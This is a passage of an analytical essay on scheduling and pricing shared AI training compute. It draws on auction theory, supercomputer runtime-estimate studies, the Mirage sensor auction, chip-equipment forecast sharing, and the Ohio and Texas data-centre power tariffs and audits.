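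The milder effect, paying to keep chips from a rival, can occur without any scheming by the seller. In the first example, Lab B would pay $300 million for the slot although its run is worth only $200 million. It therefore has an incentive to write $450 million in the value row of its statement of work. The scheduler then counts Lab B's wish to block Lab A as value created by the run.

Asking labs to report the harm separately doesn't solve this. Jehiel and colleagues also analyse buyers who privately know what the good is worth to them and how much their winning would hurt others. They prove that no mechanism in their model can make a buyer's chance of winning depend on the harm it reports. The harm falls on others, so it doesn't change what the buyer would pay, and the seller has to use an average of the harm instead. In their example, there are two buyers, and values and harms are spread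 evenly between 0 and 1. The best mechanism for the seller charges every participant at least 3/8, even those with no chance of winning, and raises the minimum price from 1/2 to 3/4. The seller earns 1.11 on average, although the good is worth at most 1 to any buyer.

*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001) turned this into a general limit on efficient mechanisms, which always choose the outcome with the highest total value. Suppose Lab A knows whether its planned model would take $100 million or $500 million from its rivals, and its own profit is the same in both cases. An efficient scheduler would need to know which is true. But any given report would bring Lab A the same gain in both cases, so no system of payments based on reports can make it report differently.

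The limit still applies when private information also affects the lab that holds it. Suppose good news about a March start is worth $1 to Lab A for every 50 cents it costs rivals, while good news about a June start is worth $1 to Lab A for every 20 cents it costs them. Lab A values the two kinds of news equally, a ratio of 1. The labs together gain 50 cents from the first and 80 cents from the second, a ratio of 0.625. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that an efficient truthful mechanism exists only if the two ratios match, which would be a coincidence.

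The theorem applies when one lab has private information about its run that determines the effect on others, as developers of new models often do. If every lab instead knows exactly what it would lose from each rival's run, a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves scheme can still find the best schedule. The theorem also covers only payments based on reports, so it does not rule out a solution in which a regulator finds evidence elsewhere.

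### A provider with its own interests

So far we have assumed that the provider follows its own rules. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) calls an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in a way that no single bidder could detect. A second-price auction isn't credible, because a bidder who offers $100 and is charged $99 can't tell whether there was really a rival bid of $99. One auctioneer in Connecticut admitted that he had charged a customer the full amount of the customer's mail-in bid on every lot.

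Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction that maximises revenue and charges only the winner cannot be both credible and truthful if each participant submits just one sealed bid. A first-price auction with sealed bids is credible but gives bidders a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. An ascending auction is credible and truthful but takes many rounds.

The 2022 mechanism, with its single sealed statement, lets a dishonest provider announce prices for a half-full cluster when the cluster is empty, overstate the risk of a March start, or evict a lab and claim that the other jobs were booked earlier. To the lab, each of these could look innocent. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) predicts that cheating will be a bigger problem where bids are sealed, feedback is limited or there is only one seller, and a large cluster could easily meet all three conditions. Google has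 faced a similar accusation. As *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) recounts, the US Department of Justice sued the company in 2023, in effect arguing that it had used its position as auctioneer to manipulate advertising auctions.

A provider may also care which lab wins. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. All three rent out chips, and Google also trains its own models. Suppose a provider owns 20% of Lab A, and Lab B's run would cost Lab A $300 million. Turning Lab B away is then worth $60 million to the provider. The provider would give up only the $1.3 million that Lab B would have paid under the 2022 price rule for its ten weeks on an empty cluster.

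The provider could follow the rules of the schedule, run every job exactly as promised, and still quietly tell Lab A what Lab B had forecast. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) makes a related point about side deals, which is that even if a seller announces everything publicly, bidders may be unable to verify that it didn't approach one of them beforehand. A lab that suspects this has a reason to keep its plans from the provider too, and sealing its report from everyone else doesn't help with that.

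### Deals between labs

Labs can also collude against the provider. Suppose Lab A is certain to need 50,000 chips from March. If it says so, Lab B's quote for 40,000 chips rises to $92 million. If it reports a 1% chance instead, Lab B pays about $1.4 million, and both runs still fit on the cluster. Lab A's own slot and price don't change. By agreeing on a false forecast, the two labs save about $91 million, and Lab B can give Lab A part of it. This deal wouldn't work under the HP Labs contract, because Lab A's forecast doesn't affect Lab B's bill.

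Whether such deals last depends heavily on side payments. In the mechanism by Jehiel and colleagues, all buyers would be better off if they all refused to take part. But if the others stay away, any one buyer can return and buy the good for slightly less than it is worth, so the boycott collapses. If buyers can pay each other, they can usually find an agreement that benefits them all, unless one buyer values the good far more than the rest do. A seller who anticipates a particular agreement can design a mechanism that gives some members a reason to break it.

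Antitrust penalties make open payments between labs risky, but a lab could instead pay another with cheap chips or a generous licence. Rivalry discourages collusion, since a lab that gains from its competitor's delay has a reason to break any promise to help. Public prices make collusion easier to police, because if three labs have agreed to stay out of each other's months, a breach shows up on the menu the same day. Akbarpour and Li mention a similar argument for keeping the winner of an auction secret, so that bidders can betray a ring unnoticed.

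### What it takes to deter a false report

A lab that cares only about money will report honestly if every false report satisfies

cost inside the mechanism + chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false report

The next table applies this condition to some of the earlier examples. The costs follow from the two mechanisms, while the gains are illustrative: $50 million for complete secrecy, $60 million for delaying a rival and $20 million for staying below a reporting threshold.

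| False report | Gain | Cost inside the mechanism | Penalty needed at 10% detection | Penalty needed at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for a run that is 90% likely, late price $200 million | $45 million | $81 million | None | None |
| The same, late price $110 million | $45 million | $8.1 million | $369 million | $74 million |
| 65% for a run that is 90% likely, late price $200 million | $12.5 million | $6.25 million | $63 million | $13 million |
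| Phantom job in the 2022 mechanism | $60 million | $0 | $600 million | $120 million |
| 57 days instead of 60 in the 2022 mechanism | $20 million | About $0 | $200 million | $40 million |

A strong contract is enough by itself to stop a lab from hiding its run completely, though the lab still shades its forecast. In the other rows, deterrence depends almost entirely on detection. At a 10% chance of detection, the penalty needed can be several times the price of the chips, and a provider may hesitate to demand that from one of its largest customers.

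Detecting a false report requires evidence of what the lab believed when it made the report, such as its internal plans. A fine that depends only on whether the run took place is another scoring rule, and a lab with a large enough stake will misreport under it too. Audits can supply better evidence, but they will sometimes accuse an honest lab. If that happens with probability e, an honest lab also expects to pay penalties, so the deterrent effect depends on the difference between the detection rate and e. With 50% detection and 10% false accusations, the penalty in the second row rises from $74 million to $92 million, and an honest lab expects to lose $9 million per report.

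The alternative is to reduce what a lab gains by lying. Sealed reports reduce the gain from hiding plans, provided the prices don't reveal them. Prices are fairly easy to blur. A provider could update them only once a quarter, which would lose some efficiency but keep reports honest, because the 2022 truthfulness theorem holds even for badly chosen prices. Blurring the risks does more to weaken the incentive to be honest. If the scheduler rounds them to the nearest 10 percentage points, they can be off by 5, and with a top job value of $400 million the limit on gains from lying rises to $40 million. The scheduler could use exact risks internally and show customers the rounded ones, but then customers would have to trust a provider they can't check.

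It helps if the provider waits until the runs have started and then publishes all statements, prices and evictions. Labs can then verify that it kept to its rules, and a provider that invented a booking would have to show it in the record. By then the plans are also worth less to rivals. If the delay cuts the secrecy stake from $50 million to $10 million, the shift under the contract falls from 25 points to 5. Cryptographic auctions let bidders check the seller without revealing everything at once. However, *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* notes that an earlier design of this type is credible only if very high values are sufficiently rare. A market in which a few frontier runs are worth far more than everything else might not meet that condition.

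A neutral operator, with no chips to sell and no shares in any lab, would have no reason to favour Lab A or inflate prices. Labs would still want to delay each other, so the operator would need the same penalties for phantom jobs. Neutrality also doesn't help with regulation. If the operator reports large planned runs to a regulator, labs near the reporting threshold have as much reason to understate their runs as before. If it doesn't report them, the regulator gets no advance warning.

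## What users and buyers reported on shared computers and in chip supply

Supercomputer centres have asked users to forecast the length of their own jobs since the 1990s, and their logs record both the forecast and the actual run time. These users had much less at stake than AI labs do, because rivals gained little from learning how long a job would run and no legal duty depended on its length. The forecasts were still poor, so it matters how much of the error was deliberate.

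### Runtime estimates on supercomputers

Suppose the next job in the queue needs all 100 processors of a machine, and a running job will occupy 40 of them for another four hours. A strict queue leaves the other 60 idle until then. With backfilling, the scheduler starts jobs from further down the queue that fit on those 60 processors and will finish within four hours. This requires a runtime for each job, so users state one when they submit it. The scheduler kills any job that exceeds its stated runtime, because letting it continue would delay the jobs behind it.

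Under this rule, users seem to be worse off whether they ask for too much time or too little. A three-hour job fits the gap if its owner asks for three hours, but has to wait if the owner asks for five. If the owner asks for two, the job starts early but is stopped before it finishes.

Mu'alem and Feitelson (2001), in *Utilization, Predictability, Workloads, and User Runtime Estimates in Scheduling the IBM SP2*, compared users' runtime estimates with actual runtimes for about 175,000 jobs logged from 1996 to 2000 on three IBM machines, at Cornell, in San Diego and at Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology. Between 23% and 33% of the jobs ran for less than 90 seconds, many probably because they crashed on starting. Among jobs that ran longer and ended normally, the share of requested time used was spread almost evenly from zero to 100%, so a job with a ten-hour request was about as likely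 to finish in one hour as in nine.

Some users requested too little time. Between 4% and 13% of jobs ended at exactly the requested time, nearly all because the system killed them. A few owners may have planned for this by saving checkpoints and resuming later. Mu'alem and Feitelson estimate that, at the Swedish centre, this applied to at most about a quarter of the jobs that reached their limit. They conclude that users cared much more about keeping their jobs from being killed than about helping the scheduler pack them tightly.

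Tsafrir (2006), in *Modeling, Evaluating, and Improving the Performance of Supercomputer Scheduling*, found that 90% of jobs used the same 20 runtime estimates, mostly round figures such as ten minutes or an hour. The most popular estimate was usually the longest time the centre allowed. A job with that estimate can hardly ever fill a gap in the schedule, so its owner gave up the chance of an early start to avoid the risk of overrunning, or to avoid having to think about the estimate.

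Centres still ask users for runtime estimates, and *Mastering HPC Runtime Prediction* describes killed jobs and longer waits as the same two problems caused by wrong estimates.

### Padding and honest uncertainty

An estimate far above the eventual runtime can be honest, because the kill rule makes users name a safe upper limit. Suppose a job has a 90% chance of finishing in two hours and a 10% chance of needing eight. Each extra hour requested adds ten minutes to the expected wait, so asking for eight hours instead of two adds an hour. Asking for two hours brings a 10% risk of losing the job. If that loss would set the user back by more than ten hours, eight is the better request. Nine times out of ten, the job will then use only a quarter of its requested time, even though the user knew the exact odds.

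Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004) tested whether users could give better estimates when there was no threat of having their jobs killed and they were offered a reward for accuracy. The reward was a raffle, according to AuYoung, Vahdat and Snoeren in *Evaluating the Impact of Inaccurate Information in Utility-Based Scheduling*. About half of the users gave a better estimate, but the overall average improved only slightly, from 61% inaccurate to 57% according to a later dissertation, *On the user-scheduler relationship in high-performance computing*.

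So the fear of having a job killed and the lack of any reward together accounted for only about four of the 61 points. The dissertation treats this as refuting what it calls the Padding Hypothesis, the common assumption that users know roughly how long their jobs will take and add a margin. AuYoung and colleagues interpret the San Diego work the same way and say that most users are inherently unable to improve their estimates.

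That may be too strong. Users could often find out more by timing a small version of the job or looking up the last one, but a raffle gives them little reason to spend an afternoon on it. The test distinguishes padding from ignorance, but it can't show whether a user who didn't know could have found out. This matters to a provider because a larger payment can motivate users to find out more but can't remove uncertainty they have no way to resolve. Under the HP Labs contract, the average cost of a 20-point error on a $100 million reservation would far exceed the cost of an afternoon's work.

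### Predictions from past jobs

If users can't or won't forecast well, the scheduler could do it for them. Mu'alem and Feitelson tested this on the Cornell log. For each job, they took the average length of earlier runs of the same program by the same user on the same number of processors, and added one and a half standard deviations as a safety margin. These predictions were more accurate than the users' estimates, but they were too short for 12,001 of 62,630 jobs (19%), which the scheduler would have killed. Mu'alem and Feitelson concluded that the idea wasn't feasible.

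In *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates*, Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson noticed that schedulers used a user's runtime estimate both as a forecast and as a time limit. They kept the estimate as the limit but had the scheduler plan with a separate prediction, the average length of the user's last two finished jobs. If a job runs longer than predicted, the scheduler replaces the prediction with the user's estimate and plans again.

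This correction is essential. Without it, the scheduler believes that overdue jobs have already freed their processors, promises those processors to the next job in the queue and stops filling gaps. In their simulations, waits could then become up to ten times as long. With the correction, the simulations gave these results on the three earlier machines and a larger one in San Diego:

| Machine | Accuracy of estimates | Accuracy of predictions | Average wait with estimates | Average wait with predictions |
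|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, 128 processors | 32% | 60% | 363 minutes | 326 minutes |
| Cornell, 512 processors | 39% | 62% | 21 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Sweden, 100 processors | 47% | 60% | 114 minutes | 96 minutes |
| San Diego, 1,152 processors | 31% | 61% | 130 minutes | 102 minutes |

Accuracy here is the shorter of the predicted and actual times divided by the longer, averaged over jobs. On every machine, an average of two numbers that any user could have looked up was more accurate than the users' own estimates. The comparison is a little unfair to users, because they were setting a limit on how long a job could run, while the scheduler was only predicting how long it would run.

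In a version of the scheme tuned for predictability, the share of jobs that started later than promised rose from 0.1–1.5% to 1.3–3.8%, but the long delays got shorter. On the smaller San Diego machine, the average delay among late jobs fell from 513 minutes to 92. For centres that can't accept more late starts, Tsafrir and colleagues suggest a stricter variant in which a job may fill a gap only if its owner's own limit also fits. A provider with a 50,000-chip run waiting to start would presumably choose that variant.

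These results come from replaying old logs, so the users in them couldn't react to the new rule. In a live system, somebody with a long job could first run two dummy jobs of one minute each, which would use very little computing time. The scheduler would then predict one minute for the long job, start it in a gap too short for it, and let it keep running up to its owner's limit after the prediction proved wrong. The prediction engine that Babaioff and colleagues suggest would need some protection against the same trick.

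For years, many researchers doubted that bad estimates did any harm. Mu'alem and Feitelson doubled every user's estimate and found that jobs on the whole did better. Average slowdown (the time from submission to finish, divided by running time) fell by 14% to 23% under a cautious form of backfilling, which never lets a job delay anything ahead of it in the queue. Tsafrir later showed that inflated estimates make the scheduler predict larger gaps than there are, so more short jobs move ahead and the job at the head of the queue keeps being pushed back. The average improves because most jobs are short. On a cluster for training runs, the job being pushed back would be the one with $400 million at stake. Doubling perfect estimates also helped more than doubling the users' own, so the inaccuracy itself didn't cause the improvement.

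AI labs should be able to forecast durations better than these users did, because a lab will have measured its training speed on smaller runs before it commits 50,000 chips to a big one. But labs' runs would be harder for a scheduler to predict than those of supercomputer users, many of whom ran the same program repeatedly.

The logs contain no evidence about how well users forecast start dates, because supercomputer users submit a job when it is ready to run and say only how long it will take. For a training run, the date it will be ready is probably harder to predict than its length, and a lab would have to forecast that date months ahead.

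### The Mirage auction

Mirage was a real auction for computing time. Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley used it from December 2004 to allocate 148 small wireless sensors on which researchers tested network software. It comes closer to the case of three labs sharing a cluster because only a few groups took part and many of them wanted all the sensors. *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) describes the first four months, when 11 active research projects placed 322 bids and received 312,148 sensor-hours.

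Users paid in a virtual currency. Outside projects started with 1,000 units and Intel's own with 2,000. The system divided each auction's proceeds among the accounts, so that groups who stayed away at busy times could save up. Once an hour, the auction ranked all bids by the price offered per sensor-hour and worked down the list to fill the next 72 hours. Winners paid what they had bid. The designers knew users could manipulate these rules but went ahead, partly because nobody had a better design ready for this kind of auction and partly to see what users would do.

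Demand was uneven enough to make an auction worthwhile. Bids per sensor-hour varied by a factor of more than 10,000, and prices rose sharply in the weeks before conference deadlines. Users also tried hardest to manipulate the system during those weeks.

The mildest trick was to bid low when nobody else seemed interested, which users could see because all bids were public. One user often offered 1 or 2 units. An auction could close on such understated bids and give the sensors to a group that wanted them less, because Mirage's users bid once and perhaps changed the bid once more. In theory, the users who wanted the time most would have kept raising their bids until they won.

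The next trick, bidding for shorter blocks, did much more damage. When all 72 hours were sold, one new hour came up for sale every hour. A bid for 32 hours could not win until 32 hours had accumulated, but a bid for 16 could win after 16, however low it was. Users noticed and asked for 16 hours. Others then asked for fewer, and eventually winning bids were down to two hours. Experiments that needed a long uninterrupted block could no longer get one, and the operators could no longer tell from the requested durations how much time anybody needed.

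On 29 March 2005, Ng and colleagues changed the auction's rules. Bids became sealed, and users could buy time up to 104 hours ahead, but every job had to start within 72 hours. A 32-hour job that starts at hour 72 ends at hour 104, so long and short bids became eligible at the same time, and asking for less time no longer gave users an advantage.

Four days later, a user found another gap. The auction offered 97 sensors of the more popular type, and the approaching deadline meant that everybody else was asking for all 97. These were the bids:

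| Bidder | Sensors | Hours | Bid | Price per sensor-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 2 | 97 | 32 | 1,590 | 0.51 |
| User 1 | 40 | 4 | 130 | 0.81 |
| User 1 | 24 | 4 | 5 | 0.05 |
| User 1 | 33 | 4 | 1 | 0.008 |

Ng and colleagues print User 2's price as 0.0512, but 1,590 units for 3,104 sensor-hours is 0.51 per sensor-hour. User 1's expensive bid ranked first and took 40 sensors. Nobody else's bid fitted into the remaining 57, so User 1 got those for 6 units. All 97 sensors cost User 1 136 units for four hours, or 0.35 per sensor-hour. To win them with a single bid, User 1 would have had to offer more than 199 units.

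Ng and colleagues called this a sandwich attack. They proposed replacing the ranking with a slower calculation that searches for the best combination of bids. They also proposed limiting each user to one bid at a time and charging a fee for changing a bid. They expected users to find further strategies even against a truthful version, such as waiting for a cheaper auction.

The 2022 mechanism would have stopped most of this, because low bids can't change its posted prices and the remainder of a split job is never priced low. Requesting too little time is also less attractive for a training run than for a sensor experiment, although a lab with good checkpoints could book a long run as a series of short ones.

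On Mirage, a handful of academics with play money and a paper deadline needed less than a week to get round a rule its designers had just repaired. This suggests that a weakness would not stay hidden for long. Labs sharing a training cluster would find free phantom jobs and early placeholder bookings much easier to discover than the sandwich attack, and would gain far more from them.

AuYoung and colleagues later used 15 months of Mirage data and a supercomputer log from San Diego to simulate users misstating the value of their jobs. They shifted each job's stated value up or down at random by a varying amount. When stated values were unrelated to the true ones, a scheduler that relied on them delivered about half as much value as an ordinary queue with backfilling. If people knew the value of their jobs at least as well as supercomputer users know their runtimes, the scheduler delivered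 20% to 100% more value than traditional methods.

That is encouraging for a cloud with thousands of customers, but the simulated errors came from honest confusion or from rich users overbidding. A rival trying to block a competitor doesn't make errors at random. And on a cluster with room for two of three runs, one exaggerated value can decide who is left out.

### Soft orders for chip-making machines

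Chip makers are in much the same position as AI labs when they buy production equipment. The machines are expensive, often customised and slow to build, so a chip maker tells its suppliers months ahead what it expects to buy, in forecasts known as soft orders. It places a binding order later, and until then it can postpone or cancel. The buyer has a reason to forecast high, because it gets its machine sooner if the supplier starts building early, and the supplier bears much of the loss if the buyer changes its mind.

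*Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (Özer, Zheng and Chen, 2011) reports laboratory experiments on such forecasts. One participant played a manufacturer with private information about demand and sent a forecast to another, who played the supplier and decided how much capacity to build. The forecasts contained real information and the suppliers partly relied on them, even though lying carried no penalty and the participants had no way to build a reputation. In the simplest theory, the forecasts would be worthless, because every manufacturer would announce the highest plausible number whatever it expected, and every supplier would ignore it.

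People don't seem to lie as much as they could, which offers some hope that labs would report honest arrival odds in the 2022 mechanism, where they can also misstate them without penalty. But the participants were individuals playing for modest sums, and nobody outside the game would read their forecasts. A lab's forecast would probably pass through several departments, where someone would ask how a rival could use it.

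*Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2003) studied one supplier and one buyer. It used their soft orders, final orders, production times and delivery dates to estimate what costs would make the supplier's choice of production start dates sensible. The supplier was wary, behaving as if a cancellation cost it about twice as much as a delay and holding a finished machine cost about three times as much as a delay.

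The last ratio alone would make a supplier very slow to act. Suppose it loses $3 for every day that a machine is finished early and $1 for every day that it is late. Starting a day later saves $3 if the machine would have been early and costs $1 if it would have been late. The supplier should keep postponing until

chance of being early × 3 = chance of being late × 1

which means finishing late three times out of four. The risk of cancellation would push the start back further. A buyer that shares its forecasts to get machines on time gains little from a supplier that responds like this.

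Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues (2005) studied data on one buyer and many suppliers in *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*. They measured how often and how far the buyer revised its forecasts, and what fraction of forecast orders it never placed. Suppliers that had received unreliable forecasts were worse at delivering on the requested date. The buyer sent more inflated forecasts to suppliers with a record of poor service.

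Inflated requests and discounting reinforce each other. If a cloud provider learns to discount a lab's requests by 30%, a lab that needs 50,000 chips has to ask for about 71,000. The provider then sees 21,000 chips go unclaimed and discounts the next request more heavily. A newcomer that asks for exactly what it needs gets too little. This evidence comes from trading records rather than an experiment, so another factor, such as a sudden slump in demand for chips, could have produced part of the pattern.

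Still, of all these cases, chip equipment is the most like a market with a few large labs. The customers are few and large, the seller has to commit before the buyer does, and the two expect to deal with each other again. That last feature can discipline a lab even when the mechanism itself doesn't. Suppose a phantom booking that delays a rival is worth $60 million to a lab, and the provider responds by giving the lab slightly worse service on every later run. The lab will be deterred if

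loss per later run × discounted number of later runs > $60 million

With four large runs a year and future losses discounted by 10% a year, the discounted number of later runs is about 37, so a loss of $1.6 million per run is enough. The lab in the earlier example, which loses $30 million for each week of delay, would lose that much from a delay of about nine hours. If the lab believes the race will end in two years, it counts only about seven later runs, so the provider has to impose a loss of $8.4 million on each, or about two days' delay.

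Those are mild punishments, and a provider could impose them without a contract clause. But they depend on the provider being able to tell a phantom booking from an honest change of plan. The equipment suppliers didn't know their customers' intentions, and they gave worse service to customers with more revisions and unplaced orders, whatever the reason. The same approach would penalise an AI lab that postponed training to improve safety along with one that had never meant to train. It would do little about small distortions, which take years to show up in a lab's record. A lab that has lost one provider's trust can also take its next run to another, where it starts with a clean record unless the providers share information.

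## Power requests by data centres in Ohio and Texas

Data-centre developers have to request a grid connection years before a building opens, and the utility decides which lines and substations to build based partly on those requests. As with soft orders for chip-making machines, the customer has a reason to ask for too much. Such requests used to cost almost nothing in Ohio and Texas, but both states have now put a price on them. Each request covers a whole site for many years rather than a single training run, but this is the closest large test of how reliable the industry's forecasts are once they cost money.

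### Ohio's moratorium and tariff

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped connecting new data centres in March 2023 because it was short of transmission capacity. By the summer of 2025, 50 customers wanted a total of 30 gigawatts (GW), about three times New York City's peak demand according to *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026). AEP Ohio's existing customers together peak at 8 to 10.5 GW.

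In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio told AEP Ohio to lift the moratorium and introduce a special tariff, a published set of prices and terms, for data centres (PUCO, 2025). Of two proposed settlements, the commission adopted the one from AEP Ohio, the commission's staff and the state's consumer advocate. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and a manufacturers' group had backed the other.

The terms apply to new sites of 25 megawatts (MW) or more. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* lists them:

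| Term | What the customer accepts |
|---|---|
| Study fee | $10,000 to $100,000, depending on size |
| Growth period | Up to four years, starting at 50% or more of the final capacity |
| Contract length | The growth period plus eight years |
| Minimum bill | Up to 85% of contracted capacity, used or not |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges, unless the customer has strong credit and ample cash |
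| Early exit | Three years of minimum charges, and only once five years have passed since the growth period |
| Cancellation before opening, or a delay of over a year | All of the utility's construction costs |

The minimum bill covers a slightly smaller share of contracted capacity for small sites. A 50 MW customer pays for at least 36.25 MW, or 72.5% of its contract, and a 100 MW customer for at least 82.5 MW. Under the tariff's formula, the full 85% applies from about 117 MW upwards.

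With a four-year growth period, the contract runs for 12 years and the customer can first leave after year nine. Leaving then saves it no money, because the exit fee is three years of minimum charges, the same amount it would owe if it left the site idle until year 12.

Two further rules address loopholes that also exist on a shared computing cluster. AEP Ohio adds up the loads of companies with a common owner, so a developer can't avoid the tariff by splitting one site into several small ones. A customer that wants a smaller contract can ask the utility to transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data centre, but both must declare in writing that neither paid the other anything beyond the costs of the transfer, which rules out resale at a profit.

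Developers' interest shrank at each step. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* gives the figures from a letter that the utility sent to the commission in February 2026:

| Stage | Power | What developers had committed |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiries before the tariff | More than 30,000 MW | Little or nothing |
| Paid studies | 13,023 MW at 36 sites | A fee and control of a specific piece of land |
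| Signed contracts | 5,642 MW | Minimum bills for up to 12 years |

More than half of the capacity dropped out at each step, even though the first step cost little. The average site in the paid studies was about 360 MW, so the fee came to less than $300 per megawatt, which is too little to make a serious developer give up a large data centre. But developers also had to show that they owned, leased or had an option on the land, and they already knew the contract terms, so anyone who didn't intend to sign had no reason to pay for a study.

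### Where the missing 24 gigawatts went

AEP Ohio says speculative projects declined to sign, "effectively filtering them out". The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in the state's Supreme Court, says the 30 GW was inflated to begin with. In The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, the association's president called the number a claim for the media that the utility had never used for planning.

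A forecast that AEP, the utility's parent company, gave to the regional grid operator PJM partly supports him. In AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (September 2025), the queue stood at 38 GW, but AEP based its calculation for new Ohio data centres on only the 13 GW with paid studies. It multiplied that by 85%, the highest minimum bill under the tariff, to get 11.1 GW.

But the planning figure was also too high. The same calculation gives 4.8 GW when it uses the contracts that developers eventually signed. AEP states in its presentation that new loads need a signed agreement to enter the forecast, but it made an exception for the Ohio studies, none of which had one yet. AEP Ohio has since told the commission that PJM planning will use the signed total.

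Overestimates of demand can cost other customers money long before anyone builds a data centre. PJM runs a market that pays power plants to be available in future years, and a high forecast raises the amount of capacity it buys. Utilities pass on developers' forecasts and may have their own reason to inflate them, because high forecasts justify more construction. AEP has expanded its capital plan to $72 billion on the basis of projected data-centre demand, according to *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (Prabhakar, 2025), a paper from the Buckeye Institute, an Ohio think tank.

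Prabhakar's main complaint is that the tariff drives away real projects. A developer can go to another state or generate its own power on site. Small gas turbines produce electricity at $67 to $112 per megawatt-hour, compared with $39 to $56 for large plants on the grid. But a developer can have one running in 12 to 18 months, while a grid connection in the region can take four to five years. The tariff's twelve years of minimum bills also make on-site generation more attractive.

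Some developers probably did leave, but Indiana is a weaker example than Prabhakar suggests. AEP's subsidiary there has an 80% minimum, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon accepted it. A difference of five percentage points seems unlikely to explain the loss of 24 GW in Ohio. The speed of on-site power is a stronger reason to leave, but it would have attracted developers in a hurry under the old terms too.

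Projects that the tariff drove elsewhere are also hard to tell from duplicate requests. Suppose a company asks for 300 MW in Ohio and 300 MW in Indiana, plans to build only one site, and chooses Indiana. The Ohio request was always likely to lapse, but the tariff may have influenced the choice. Separating the two effects would require finding out what the owner of each withdrawn project would have done under the old rules. The age of the requests also explains some of the fall. AEP Ohio was already citing 30 GW of enquiries in May 2024, and an honest plan from that spring could easily have been abandoned by the time contracts arrived.

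Leaving aside developers' choices between sites, another utility company's experience suggests that a large share of the requests are probably speculative. *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Exelon, which owns utilities in several other states, saw its pipeline of "highly probable" data centres shrink by 40% after it introduced stricter collateral rules.

### The queue in Texas

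The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. Developers had asked it for 48 GW in 2023 and 63 GW by the end of 2024. Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* puts the total at 226 GW in November 2025. By August 2026 the total was 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand, and data centres accounted for about 90% of the requested power.

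Stanciuc attributes this more to the rules than to deceit. A developer could file requests for several sites at little cost and build on only one. Developers also had reason to file early, because a company that waited for financing could end up behind a speculative request filed two years earlier. The same incentives produce placeholder bookings and phantom jobs on the three-lab cluster. In ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026), ERCOT and data-centre representatives both acknowledge that many of the 1,800 projects had no financing and no company willing to rent the servers. The queue had become so large that ERCOT could no longer issue demand forecasts.

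In 2026 ERCOT stopped studying each project separately and began studying them in batches, working out how much power the grid can give each project. The first batch, Batch Zero, is open to sites of 75 MW or more that meet certain conditions. Most had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, according to Butler Snow's *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections*, so a 300 MW site needed $15 million. A lawyer for the state's utility commission described the payment as an incentive to "rightsize" projects.

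About 205 GW qualified. In a breakdown from late July, ERCOT (2026) excluded 315 projects with 274 GW because they had no suitable earlier study, and another 47 because their developers hadn't submitted a technical model on time. The categories add up to slightly more than the total in the queue. This is a poorer test of the effect of money than Ohio's, because most of the excluded projects failed on paperwork. Some may have been serious but too new to have a study. The 205 GW that qualified is still more than twice the grid's record demand.

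### The audit ordered in August

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres moving through this process. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) states that no project may proceed until the audit is complete, and that the state will refuse to connect any project that fails. ERCOT had planned similar checks for later and moved them to the start of the process.

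Developers had mostly qualified for Batch Zero by signing declarations. In the audit, ERCOT will ask for the documents behind them, including purchase orders for equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive, binding contracts with builders, and a contract with whoever will use the site (ERCOT, 2026). It can also inspect sites due to open soon. Developers have to disclose any "substantially similar" requests, a rule meant to catch duplicates. ERCOT will let them explain inconsistencies, and will disqualify those that fail or don't reply.

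The threat seems to matter. Two state agencies surveyed data-centre operators about their water and electricity use without such a threat, and only 28 companies had responded by August, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

A chance to correct mistakes also matters. ERCOT had reviewed 290 of the technical models, which describe how a site will behave electrically, and found only about 18% acceptable at first. A faulty model is not evidence of whether the developer means to build, so an auditor who treated every defective submission as a lie would have rejected most of those reviewed.

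The pause also held up 17 large sites, with an eventual demand of 6.6 GW, that had finished every step except the final approval to switch on. Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reports an estimate by the research firm BNEF that the delay could cost projects up to $15 billion. Spread over the 49.8 GW, that would be about $300,000 per megawatt, or six times the payment required to enter Batch Zero. The pause did not apply to sites between 25 and 75 MW, although they have to answer a separate questionnaire about their effects on local communities. In April there were 157 of these sites, totalling 8.8 GW. The exemption gives developers a reason to keep sites just under 75 MW, though these figures do not show that they have done so.

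In September ERCOT told utilities which projects it had included, subject to the audit. *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026) reported on 18 November that the state's environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data-centre permits. ERCOT's report on the audit is due on 10 December, and the utility commission meets a week later, so the number of projects that fail isn't known yet. The grid study will miss its deadline of 9 April 2027, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026).

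### The best request under a minimum bill

Ohio's minimum bill penalizes a customer for requesting too much power but not for requesting too little, whereas the HP Labs contract charges for errors in both directions. A customer that requests too little suffers only if it can't get the extra power it needs.

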